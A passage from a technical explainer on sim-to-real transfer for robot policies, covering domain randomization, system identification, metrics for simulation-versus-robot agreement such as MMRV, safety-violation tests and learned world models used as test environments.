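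A common remedy for world models is to train several predictors and reduce the reward wherever they disagree. In the released ANYmal network, disagreement ranked the errors well but greatly understated their size. At 100 steps, the true value lay within one standard deviation in 4.6 percent of cases, instead of the expected 68 percent or so. Predictors trained on the same recording can also make the same mistakes. When Singh added the disagreement penalty to a simulator rebuilt from the original recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every physics episode. In a simulator trained on the 6 million steps, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step.

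A second simulator exposes errors in the first that it doesn't share. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the policy that scored 76 percent would average 60 percent in a second simulator with unrelated errors. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would average 68 percent. Some correlation is likely, because most simulators share assumptions such as rigid bodies. The second simulator is an independent check only if developers don't use it to select the policy. If they choose the policy with the best average over both, the winner averages about 71 percent, and they have no independent simulator left to show that this score is too high. The second simulator can also have its own errors, as Webots did with Saturn Lite.

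People can also find exploits by watching the behavior, which is how researchers noticed the surfing seekers, or by questioning scores that seem too good, as Feldt did. But an overlap of half a millimetre is hard to see in a rendered video, and an impossible torque may not be visible at all. With world models, the same network produces both the video and the error. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that automatic checkers may miss the false events that the generator produces.

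A few trials on the robot can show where the simulator is reliable. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes a method that uses such trials to predict which policies will behave the same way in simulation and on the robot, and then searches only among those. According to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018), this took about 10 to 25 physical trials in experiments with walking and maze-solving robots. The method can't find a policy that works well on the robot but behaves differently in simulation, so it tends to favor slow, stable gaits over fast ones.

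## What does domain randomization protect against?

Domain randomization changes the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next. A policy can no longer score well by relying on one friction value or camera angle, so the method protects mainly against wrong values in the simulator. It does much less against an error that stays the same in every episode, such as an invisible lid on a simulated food container, which changing the friction does not remove.

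### How the method works

Engineers first choose which parameters to vary, such as the container's friction and mass, the delay in the motors, the lighting and the camera position. They then set a range for each, such as 0.2 to 1.2 for the friction coefficient. At the start of each episode, the software draws a new value for every parameter, and the policy attempts the lift without access to those values. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average score over a very large number of episodes.

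In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_ξ∼ρ [ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is one complete set of parameter values, drawn from the probability distribution ρ. J(π, ξ) is the average total reward that π earns in episodes simulated with ξ, and E is the average over draws of ξ. Without randomization, ξ never changes, and training maximizes J for a single simulator.

### From random textures to random physics

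In 2016 researchers flew a drone indoors with a policy trained only on varied rendered scenes. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to a task that needs precision, locating objects on a table from a single camera image. They gave every surface a random colour or pattern, moved the lights, and shifted the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, with no attempt at realism. They hoped that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. The network's average error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images and about 1.5 centimetres on real ones, which was still accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter.

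*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) randomized the simulated physics for an arm that pushes a puck to a target. The team varied 95 parameters over wide ranges. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5. Most values stayed fixed for an episode, but the sensor noise and the delay between commands changed at every step. The team did little to match the simulator to the real arm.

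The best policy had a memory, so it could work out from the arm's recent responses what kind of arm and puck it was dealing with. It succeeded in 91 percent of randomized simulations and 89 percent of 28 real trials. A policy with no memory managed 67 percent of 12 real trials, and one with neither memory nor randomization failed all ten. Peng and colleagues then retrained the best policy with one parameter at a time held fixed:

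| Held fixed in training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's segments | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Delay between commands | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise (none added) | 25% | 12 |

The samples are small, but the drops for delay and noise are too large to explain by chance. The fully randomized policy also succeeded 91 percent of the time with a packet of chips stuck under the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

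In 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced a way to widen randomization ranges automatically, so engineers no longer had to guess how much variation a policy could handle.

### Randomization in recent work

Some recent studies have removed randomization and tested the resulting policies on hardware. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained and tested in simulation without randomization. It survived simulated runs about as often as the policies trained with randomization and was only slightly slower, but the physical bicycle vibrated strongly and fell over immediately. The simulated tests did not reveal this problem because they used the same fixed settings as the training.

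*AffordSim* (2026) reports a more detailed comparison, in which a real arm had to put a banana on a plate. Four policies trained on simulated demonstrations had ten attempts each under each training condition. Together they succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts when training varied the background, the lighting and the object's position. They succeeded in 11 without the lighting variation, 7 without the background variation and 2 without the position variation. Only the drop to 2 is clearly larger than chance would explain.

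The same study varied the range of banana positions used in training. In the real trials, the banana always lay within a 10-centimetre window. Policies trained on a window of that size succeeded in 7 of 40 trials, compared with 12 for a 20-centimetre window and 11 for a 30-centimetre window. Training on a somewhat wider range than the real one may therefore help, but the 20-centimetre policies also learned from four times as many demonstrations as the 10-centimetre ones, which could explain the gain just as well.

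The best properties to vary depend on the task. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that, for arms controlled by large vision-and-language models, varying camera position and table height helped most on the real robot, more than varying lighting, background or clutter. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) found that, for an excavator clearing obstacles, varying soil and obstacle properties mattered more than varying the camera. Like many such comparisons, the excavator one was done entirely in simulation.

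Simulated comparisons can easily overstate the benefit of domain randomization. In *VLK* (2026), randomizing the lighting and camera during training raised a humanoid's success rate from 41 to 90 percent in a simulation where both varied. The paper takes this as a sign that visual variation matters on the real robot, but the test shows only that training with a kind of variation helps with that same kind. It doesn't show whether real lighting resembles the simulated variation.

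Researchers also randomize scenes when they test a finished policy. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), a widely used policy called π0.5 lost 18.7 to 31.8 percentage points, depending on the task type, when the simulated scenes varied. Such a drop shows that a policy is fragile, but a policy that shows no drop may still fail under variations the test didn't include.

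### When does randomized training provably work?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how far a policy trained this way can fall short of the best possible policy for the real robot. (They call this shortfall the "sim-to-real gap", although it compares two policies on the robot and not one policy in two environments.) Their guarantee needs several assumptions:

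- The real robot behaves exactly like one of the simulators in the randomized set.
- The software draws every simulator with equal probability, and training finds the policy with the highest possible average.
- The policy remembers everything it has observed and done during the episode.
- The robot can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps, on average at most D. A container that has rolled off the table breaks this assumption, and without it the guarantee can fail completely.
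- If the parameters vary continuously, some share of the draws must land close to the real robot, and the policy's score must change only gradually in that neighbourhood.

For M simulators and an episode of H steps, the shortfall then grows no faster than D√(M³H log(MH)). This bound grows more slowly than the largest possible loss, which is proportional to H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Intuitively, the policy spends some time finding out which simulator it is in and then behaves almost optimally. The bound is of little use for short tasks. For a five-second lift with 100 decisions and 20 simulators, the expression exceeds 2,400 even if D is 1, while the largest possible loss is 100. The bound is therefore uninformative for the lift unless the constant factor omitted from the theorem is tiny.

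The policy with the highest average score across the simulators can still fail on the one that matches the real robot, as one step of the proof shows. Suppose some policy comes within C points of the best possible score on every simulator. The policy with the highest average then falls short by at most C points on average, so its shortfalls on the M simulators add up to at most M times C. That whole sum could come from one simulator. With 20 simulators and an average shortfall of 5 points, a policy can be perfect on 19 and fail every time on the twentieth.

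### What a 95 percent score can hide

Suppose the software draws the container's friction coefficient uniformly between 0.2 and 1.2, and a policy pinches the wall with 1.18 newtons. That grip holds whenever the coefficient is at least 0.25, so the policy succeeds in 95 percent of the randomized simulations. If the real containers are greasy, with a coefficient of 0.22, the robot drops every one of them, even though 0.22 is within the randomized range.

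The 95 percent score also depends on the chosen range. Raising the top of the range to 2.2 would increase the score to 97.5 percent with the same policy, because all the added settings are easy. The score is the share of simulator settings in which the policy succeeds, and the mix of those settings may not match the mix in the workplace.

A second policy instead hooks a finger under the rim. It doesn't depend on friction, but it misses the rim in one attempt out of ten.

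| Measure | Pinching the wall | Lifting under the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all draws | 95% | 90% |
| Average over the worst tenth of draws | 50% | 90% |
| Worst draw | 0% | 90% |

Standard randomized training maximizes the average score, so it would favor the pinch. The rim would score higher under a worst-case measure or a tail measure, which averages over the worst part of the draws. But the rim is less reliable on a clean container, where the pinch never fails. Muratore and colleagues saw this trade-off in simulation with EPOpt, a method that trains on the lowest-scoring draws. It did somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under hard ones, such as low friction. Another weakness of worst-case measures is that one extreme setting decides the result. If the range includes a container that no gripper could lift, every policy scores zero.

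Plotting success against each parameter and examining the range near the measured values is more informative for validation. In this example, a plot against friction would show that the pinch fails below 0.25, and a single measurement on a greasy container would show that friction can be that low in practice.

No measure computed over the random draws helps when the real robot's conditions fall outside what was randomized. Training for TOCABI, the humanoid that fell on a gym mat, varied friction, masses and motor properties, but not how far the ground gives way. In simulations drawn from the training ranges, its conventionally randomized policies completed 94.1 percent of 2,048 episodes at the commanded speed they later attempted on the mat. When Cha and colleagues widened the ranges by 10 percent and varied the ground friction more, success fell only to 89.5 percent.

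Cha and colleagues use the equation of motion to explain the limit of domain randomization. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding an extra torque at each joint, and the simulator's equations limit the form that torque can take. Randomization covers the real robot only if some parameter setting produces the torque that accounts for the difference between simulation and reality. The researchers tested this by adding springs to the simulated joints, whose effect no setting used in training could imitate. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomization, two collapsed and one stopped making progress. The researchers' own method, which adds torques from randomly generated neural networks, covers a wider range of errors, though not all of them. It kept the robot walking, but at less than half the commanded speed.

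### Wide ranges or measured values?

Instead of randomizing over many possible robots, engineers can use system identification to match the simulator to the real one. They record the physical robot and search for the parameter values that make the simulator reproduce the recordings. Tobin and colleagues called this time-consuming and error-prone, which was part of the appeal of randomizing. Opinion has since shifted, at least among people who build walking robots. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the humanoid maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, claims that excessive randomization makes policies overcautious and has "fallen out of practice" in favour of careful identification.

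The reasoning behind the first half of the claim is sound. A policy that can't detect whether the floor is slippery has to walk on rubber in a way that would also work on ice. Memory helps only if it lets the policy detect the difference in time. Morgenstein and colleagues cite earlier research on two-legged robots for this and present no measurements of their own. *ARSTAG* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different task, where policies were trained in simulation to grasp a screw. Leaving out variation in either the background or the table and robot height raised success from 72.5 to 87.5 percent in scenes where that feature stayed fixed. When the background varied, the policy trained without background variation never succeeded, while the fully randomized one succeeded 77.5 percent of the time.

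The best-known recent case for measuring comes from work on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a first policy with default settings and ran it on the robot through four sequences of commands, five times each. They then fitted eight parameters, two for joint friction and six for the torque the motors can deliver at different speeds. A search program tried ten combinations of parameters in each of 100 rounds to match the overall spread of joint angles, joint speeds and commands in simulation to that on the robot as closely as possible. The researchers compared overall spreads because replaying the runs step by step would have worked poorly, since small errors build up and onboard sensors can't measure everything needed to start the simulator in the same state.

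A policy retrained with the fitted values ran at a sustained 5.2 metres a second, compared with 3.7 for the policy trained without them and 1.6 for Spot's standard controller. The simulated and real knee movements also matched more closely. This is strong evidence that the fitted values were better than the defaults. But the team didn't test a policy trained on wide ranges of the same eight parameters, so the results don't show that fitting works better than randomizing.

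Miller and colleagues still used randomization. They kept the fitted joint friction and torque limits fixed during training, but varied the terrain, the ground friction and the body's mass (by up to 2.5 kilograms either way) and applied random pushes. The main reply to the claim that randomization is obsolete is that engineers can measure a robot's roughly constant properties, but they can't predict from those measurements what floor or load it will encounter next. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend the same order in general, which is to reduce the gap as far as possible, train for what remains, test on the robot, and then adjust the simulator and retrain.

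Engineers can use measurements to set the randomization ranges, as they did for the static friction of the six-legged robot Saturn Lite. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) introduced a method that repeatedly shifts the ranges until a policy behaves similarly in simulation and on the robot.

Morgenstein and colleagues point out that parameter values identified in one simulator may not suit another, because the two solve the physics differently, so a team can become tied to the simulator it has tuned. Fitting parameters also can't make up for a mechanism missing from the model. Even after the eight parameters matched, Spot's legs swung forward more slowly in reality than in simulation, because the model didn't limit how much power the robot can distribute to its motors.

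## How well does success in simulation predict success on the robot?

Developers can check how far to trust a simulator by comparing how the same policies perform in simulation and on the robot. Most of the recent comparisons involve arms that move objects on a table. Their findings range from perfect agreement on which policy is best to no agreement on how often policies break safety rules. Some of this variation comes from the choice of measure.

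### Four measures of agreement

Suppose four invented policies each make many attempts to lift the plastic food container, in simulation and on the robot.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| D | 40% | 20% | 20 |

The difference in success rate averages 25 points. It is the only one of the four measures that shows that the simulation is too optimistic.

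Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a rising straight line. If x is a policy's simulated rate, y its real rate, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all the policies, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The averages are 70 and 45. Policy A is 20 points above the first and 15 above the second, so it adds 20 × 15 = 300 to the top of the fraction. The four policies together add 1,300, and the two sums under the root are 1,400 and 1,700, so r is 0.84. An r of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

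Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. When there are no ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks and n is the number of policies. A ranks first and B second in simulation, but they swap places on the robot. Both have a d of 1, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how large the gaps in real success are between policies that the simulation ranks in the wrong order. Each policy's score is the largest such gap between it and any other policy, or zero if it is in no wrongly ordered pair, and MMRV is the average of these scores. A and B are in the wrong order and 10 points apart in reality, so each scores 10. C and D score zero, so the MMRV is 5 points, usually written 0.05. If the simulation had instead ranked the policies B, C, A, D, the wrongly ordered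 pair would be A and C, which are 30 points apart. Spearman correlation would still be 0.8, but MMRV would triple to 0.15.

Subtracting 30 points from every simulated success rate would leave both correlations and the MMRV unchanged, so none of them can detect a constant error. All three metrics also depend on which policies are included. Adding a fifth policy that always fails in both settings raises the Pearson correlation from 0.84 to 0.91 and the Spearman from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the simulator predicts the other four policies' results no better than before.

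### SIMPLER and its re-test

MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that Li, Hsu and colleagues presented in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They took policies trained on real robots and ran them in simulated copies of the real setups. They also worked to reduce mismatches between simulation and reality in what the cameras show and how the arm responds to commands. The simulated results followed the real ones closely in more than 1,500 paired evaluations, which made SIMPLER the model for later work.

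In June 2026 another team tested SIMPLER and two newer simulated test suites, VLA-Arena and REALM, against new real trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The team used five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and nine tabletop tasks such as picking up objects and opening things. They changed the scenes in four ways and calculated a Spearman correlation for each.

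| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting or image quality | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Positions of objects | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not tested | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.70 |

The missing row doesn't explain SIMPLER's low average. REALM still averages 0.70 and VLA-Arena 0.60 over the three changes that all the suites cover. But SIMPLER did best on lighting and image quality.

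The team ran only five real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and change, so even a success rate pooled over nine tasks comes from about 45 rollouts. Near 50 percent success, such a rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. Some of the real rankings could therefore be wrong. With only five policies, good agreement could also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 14 have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking, so a random ordering would reach REALM's average about 12 percent of the time on a single comparison. The researchers say that their results are not a definitive ranking of simulators.

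Even so, the re-test is good evidence that a simulator that matches real results well on one set of robots and tasks may not match them as well on another. The disagreement looks less serious by MMRV than by rank correlation. MMRV averaged 0.128 for SIMPLER, 0.060 for VLA-Arena and 0.030 for REALM, so most of REALM's ranking mistakes involved policies that performed almost equally well on the robot.

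The team also checked whether each simulator exposed the same weaknesses as the real trials. In the real trials, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new positions and then new wording, while lighting and image quality had little effect. REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, new positions hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects, so a developer relying on it might spend months on the less serious weakness. However, the unfamiliar objects differed from suite to suite, which may explain part of the mismatch.

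The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how realistic each simulator is. To support this, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other foods, including a carrot and a hotdog. The success rates changed but the ranking of the policies didn't, which makes it less likely that small mismatches between objects explain the results. The test doesn't isolate realism, because the three suites run on different physics simulators and differ in their scenes and rendering.

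### An identical ranking with the wrong rates

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) obtained a perfect ranking with the SO-101, the low-cost arm from the overheating tests. He built a simulated copy of a real SO-101 setup from a scan of the room and models of household objects. He calls the copy a digital twin, although he describes no continuing updates from the real arm. The tasks are to put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, and push an object in a given direction.

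Four of the five systems were learned policies, which Hickok had fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. In the fifth, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to move the arm, and one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, did the grasping. Hickok ran every system on the same 45 layouts, once each in simulation and once each on a real table, using an overhead camera to put the real objects in matching positions.

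| System | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the robot (of 45) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The Spearman correlation is 1 and the MMRV is zero, partly by luck. π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by a single rollout on the robot, so two more successes for MolmoAct2 would have reversed their order, and the robot ranking would no longer have matched the simulation ranking. Hickok's 95 percent interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169, which is still consistent with serious ordering mistakes.

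Every system's success rate was higher in simulation than on the robot, by 9 to 31 points. In 57 of the 225 pairs, the system succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot, while the reverse happened in only 10. Hickok attributes much of the gap on the bin tasks to the real bin being far lighter than the simulated one. The arm knocks the real bin aside more easily, and an attempt fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts and 3 of 9 real ones. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at 70 to 90 percent of their real size.

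Weighing the bin and rerunning the simulation with the correct mass would test this explanation directly, but Hickok gives no results from such a test. The same mass error can also affect one policy far more than another, so subtracting the same amount from every simulated score would not recover the real scores.

In a separate experiment, Hickok tested whether the same tasks are hard in simulation and on the real arm, and for the same reasons. It compared a policy trained on real demonstrations and tested on the real arm with one trained and tested in simulation, over 906 matched episodes. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. On the spatial tasks, most failures in both settings came from poor placement when the objects were familiar, and from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it when the kind of object was unfamiliar.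 Agreement was much weaker for individual episodes. When both policies failed the same episode, they failed in the same way only 47 percent of the time. Because the two policies had different training, this experiment can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the simulator.

### When the simulated task is harder

Hickok recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success. That fits his five systems, but it isn't a general rule. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy that put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 percent of real attempts but in none of the simulated ones.

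X Square Robot, which makes both robots and policies, rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation. It matched the lights, objects and robots by hand and tuned the simulated arms until they followed recorded movements to within millimetres. It then tested its own policy, wall-oss-0.5, which had learned only from real data. In simulation, the policy kept trying to place a pair of eyeglasses, but a bad placement could fold their legs, leaving them in a state that wasn't in its training data and from which it couldn't recover.

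On another task, moving a bowl and then putting a spoon in it, the success rates were fairly close, at 100 percent on the robot and 80 percent in simulation. But the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated one typically needed about ten tries. With a tighter time limit, the simulated success rate would have been much lower.

The company reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulation and reality for a progress score that awards partial credit. For complete success, the correlation was 0.74 over all eight tasks and 0.96 over the five that need less precision. These correlations were calculated across tasks for one policy, whereas those in SO-101 Bench and the re-test were calculated across policies. They indicate which tasks this policy will do worse on, but provide no evidence about whether the better of two policies would score higher in simulation.

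SO-101 Bench and X2Real erred in opposite directions, probably in part because their policies were trained in different settings. Hickok's policies were trained in the simulator and X Square Robot's on real robots, and each set did better in the setting where it was trained. The two projects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this explanation.

The re-test of REALM offers some support. After the policies had a little practice in the simulator, the average Spearman correlation between their simulated and real results rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched those on the real robot less well than with no practice, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks. Practice also changes the policy, so unless the robot receives the retrained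 version too, the policy tested in simulation is not quite the one that will run on the robot.

### Safety violations

A simulator can predict success fairly well and still be useless for predicting dangerous or damaging behavior. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines safety rules for household tasks, such as not toppling or dropping anything while taking an object from a crowded table. In simulation, software checks the rules at every step, whether or not the robot completes the task.

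The researchers score success and safety separately because a robot can avoid violations by doing nothing. In their larger simulated study, off-the-shelf policies appeared safe in 78 to 83 percent of rollouts, but in at least half of those the arm never touched a relevant object. The main score is therefore safe success, the share of rollouts in which the policy completes the task without a violation.

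Peng and colleagues tested three policies on a physical Franka arm and in similar simulated scenes. The two tasks were taking an object from clutter and opening a drawer while keeping its path clear. Each policy did both tasks in the usual scene and in a changed one, where the target had a new color or the objects had moved. They ran 30 rollouts of each of the 12 combinations in simulation and 30 on the robot. Across the 12, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for the share of rollouts with a violation.

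Such a low correlation can conceal a large difference in how often the robot breaks rules. In the changed clutter scene, none of the 90 simulated rollouts broke a rule, but 53 of the 90 real ones did. The robot still completed the task in 28 of those 53.

The researchers conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first half of that claim depends on safe success, which ranked the three policies in the same order in simulation and on the robot in all four settings. But safe success also rewards skill, and a policy can lead on it because it completes more tasks. Violations alone give a different picture. In the changed drawer scene, the order was completely reversed:

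| Policy | Violations in simulation (of 30) | Violations on the robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4 | 19 |
| π0 | 6 | 14 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 9 | 4 |

The simulator ranked one policy above another on violations in six comparisons, but the ranking held on the real robot in only two. The evidence therefore supports using this simulator to find a policy that often finishes the task cleanly, but not the one that does the least damage.

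Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and each task had just one physical scene. A human operator judged violations on the robot, while software judged them in simulation. These differences could shift the counts, but stricter judging by the operator seems unlikely to explain a change from 0 to 53. The rules concern spills, drops and collisions with objects, so the results don't measure the risk of injuring a person.

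### What scanning the workplace adds

Developers increasingly build the simulated scene from images of the real one. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short video from a hand-held camera. Software works out where the camera was in each frame and represents the scene as a large cloud of soft colored blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It finds the robot in the cloud and uses the robot's known shape to give the scene the right scale and position. It then removes the robot from the background and divides it into links that can move. A generative model creates a virtual copy of each loose object from a few photographs, and the researchers scale the copy to the object's measured size. The simulated cameras have the same calibration as the real ones, so the policy receives images that closely resemble the workplace.

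Scanning the workplace mainly reduces visual errors. In DREAM, the physics simulator contains only the robot, the movable objects and a flat ground plane, while the rest of the workplace is a picture behind them. Such a scan also doesn't measure an object's weight or how slippery it is. Hickok had tuned the simulated objects to match the physical ones, but a simulated bin still had the wrong mass.

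Preparing individual objects carefully seems to matter a great deal. Hickok cites a 2026 study in which simulated and real results correlated at 0.90 when people had prepared the objects and scene, and at 0.51 with a default reconstruction. The study compared only ten combinations of conditions. If those behave like independent samples, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 0.62 to 0.98 and −0.18 to 0.86, so the advantage is plausible but far from certain. Hickok also cites SimFoundry, a system for generating simulated scenes, which reached a Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over five policies.

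Such results hold for the settings in which developers checked them. X Square Robot points out that several earlier projects with paired trials, including SIMPLER and the reconstruction-based PolaRiS, covered only a limited range of robot skills. (Some developers replace the physics simulator altogether with a world model, which raises separate problems.)

### From a correlation to one policy's failure rate

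Someone deciding whether to deploy a robot usually has one policy and needs to know how often it will fail. SO-101 Bench provides the numbers to check whether a correlation of 0.90 across five policies helps estimate that failure rate.

If a sixth policy succeeded in 60 percent of the simulated layouts, a straight line fitted to Hickok's five pairs of results would predict 39 percent success on the robot. But the five points scatter around the line by about 11 percentage points, and having so few points also makes the line's slope and height uncertain. The standard 95 percent prediction interval for the new policy's result on 45 real layouts runs from zero to 79 percent, so the simulated test hardly narrows the possibilities despite the high correlation and perfect ranking.

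Testing more policies would narrow the interval, but only if the new policy resembles the earlier ones. A policy that grips in an unusual way could lie far from the line. A policy chosen for its high simulated score could too, because choosing this way favors policies whose simulated scores overstate their performance on the robot.

The policies in these comparisons also fail far more often than a workplace could accept. The best system in SO-101 Bench failed in 16 of 45 real rollouts. Its results are very little help in predicting whether a policy that succeeds in 99 percent of simulated trials would succeed in 99 or 95 percent of real ones. That difference looks small on a plot of success rates, but a policy with a 95 percent success rate fails five times as often as one with a 99 percent rate.

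## Can a learned world model replace a physics simulator for testing?

A learned world model can often replace a physics simulator for ranking policies, but current ones are poor at showing how often a policy fails and why. They are attractive because they avoid most of the work of building a simulated scene. For example, nobody has to model a food container, weigh it, measure its friction or write equations for how its wall bends, because the network relies on its training recordings instead.

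### Running a policy inside a generated video

The test begins with one real image from each of the robot's cameras. The policy takes these images and an instruction as input and outputs a short sequence of movements. The world model uses the images and movements to generate what the cameras would show next. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the loop repeats until time runs out. A person or another AI model then judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task.

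*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies this way in 4,186 rollouts of up to 30 seconds. Generating these roughly 35 hours of robot motion took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For comparison, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 physical rollouts took 100 hours of human work.

The saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because a world model first needs a lot of training data. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on more than 12,000 hours of data. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used about 6,500 hours, then added recordings of the robot and tasks they planned to test.

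Errors also grow with the length of the run, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. Jeon and colleagues measured this in small networks trained on 15-frame clips to predict video of an arm pushing objects. Between the first 14 generated frames and the next 15, a standard measure of visual error nearly doubled with conventional training and rose by about half with the team's method, which trains the network on its own slightly wrong predictions. If every second of video carried an independent 2 percent chance of an error that changes the outcome, about 15 percent of 8-second runs and 45 percent of 30-second runs would go wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that following the robot's commands faithfully over a long run matters more than producing realistic images.

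Many policies need joint readings as well as images. RoboWorld calculates these readings by adding up the policy's own commands, as if the arm had moved exactly as commanded. The readings therefore never reflect the motor faults behind many of the failures described earlier. ProWorld instead predicts the joint readings along with the images.

### Google DeepMind's tests in Veo

Google DeepMind fine-tuned its video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and used it to test Gemini Robotics policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in the top pocket of a lunch bag. For ordinary scenes, they used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged the generated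 videos, which each lasted eight seconds.

Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. But the simulated rates were too low to use directly as estimates of real success. One likely cause is that Veo simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. The researchers list this first among the simulator's weaknesses. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Ranking was also easier because the eight versions belonged to one family of policies and the ordinary scenes resembled the training data.

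The team then used an image editor to add an object or a colored cloth to the overhead photograph, and a second version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras. The simulator predicted that the best policy's success would drop least with extra toys on the table, more with a new background, and most with an unfamiliar object to pick up. The researchers rebuilt these scenes physically and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success, with an MMRV of 0.06, though both figures come from only a handful of conditions. The videos also showed why the policy often failed with unfamiliar objects. When told to move a pink brush, for example, it went for a more familiar banana.

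This evidence is useful because the scenes were rebuilt. Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft, and the policies' scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with their real-world leaderboard. But the real trials behind that leaderboard did not take place in such settings, so a world model whose predictions were completely unaffected by the new surroundings would have produced the same high correlation.

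Google DeepMind used edited scenes to look for unsafe behavior too. A language model helped select scenes that contained a hazard and a request too ambiguous to reveal on its own whether the robot would act safely. In one scene, the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behavior. This shows that the method can find real hazards, but not how many it misses. The video also does not measure how hard the gripper pressed on the hand.

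### Does the policy fail in the same way?

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares why policies fail, at which stage, and under what conditions, because matching success rates can hide different kinds of failure. The researchers tested seven world models against RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed tasks, and six of the seven against both LIBERO, a simulator for single-arm tasks, and a physical G1 humanoid. Most of the benchmark therefore uses a simulator as the standard of comparison, and that simulator may not match the real world. The researchers also ran both simulators a second time to find out how much results vary by chance.

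| Measure on RoboTwin | Seven world models | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| Error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of failure stages across policies | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
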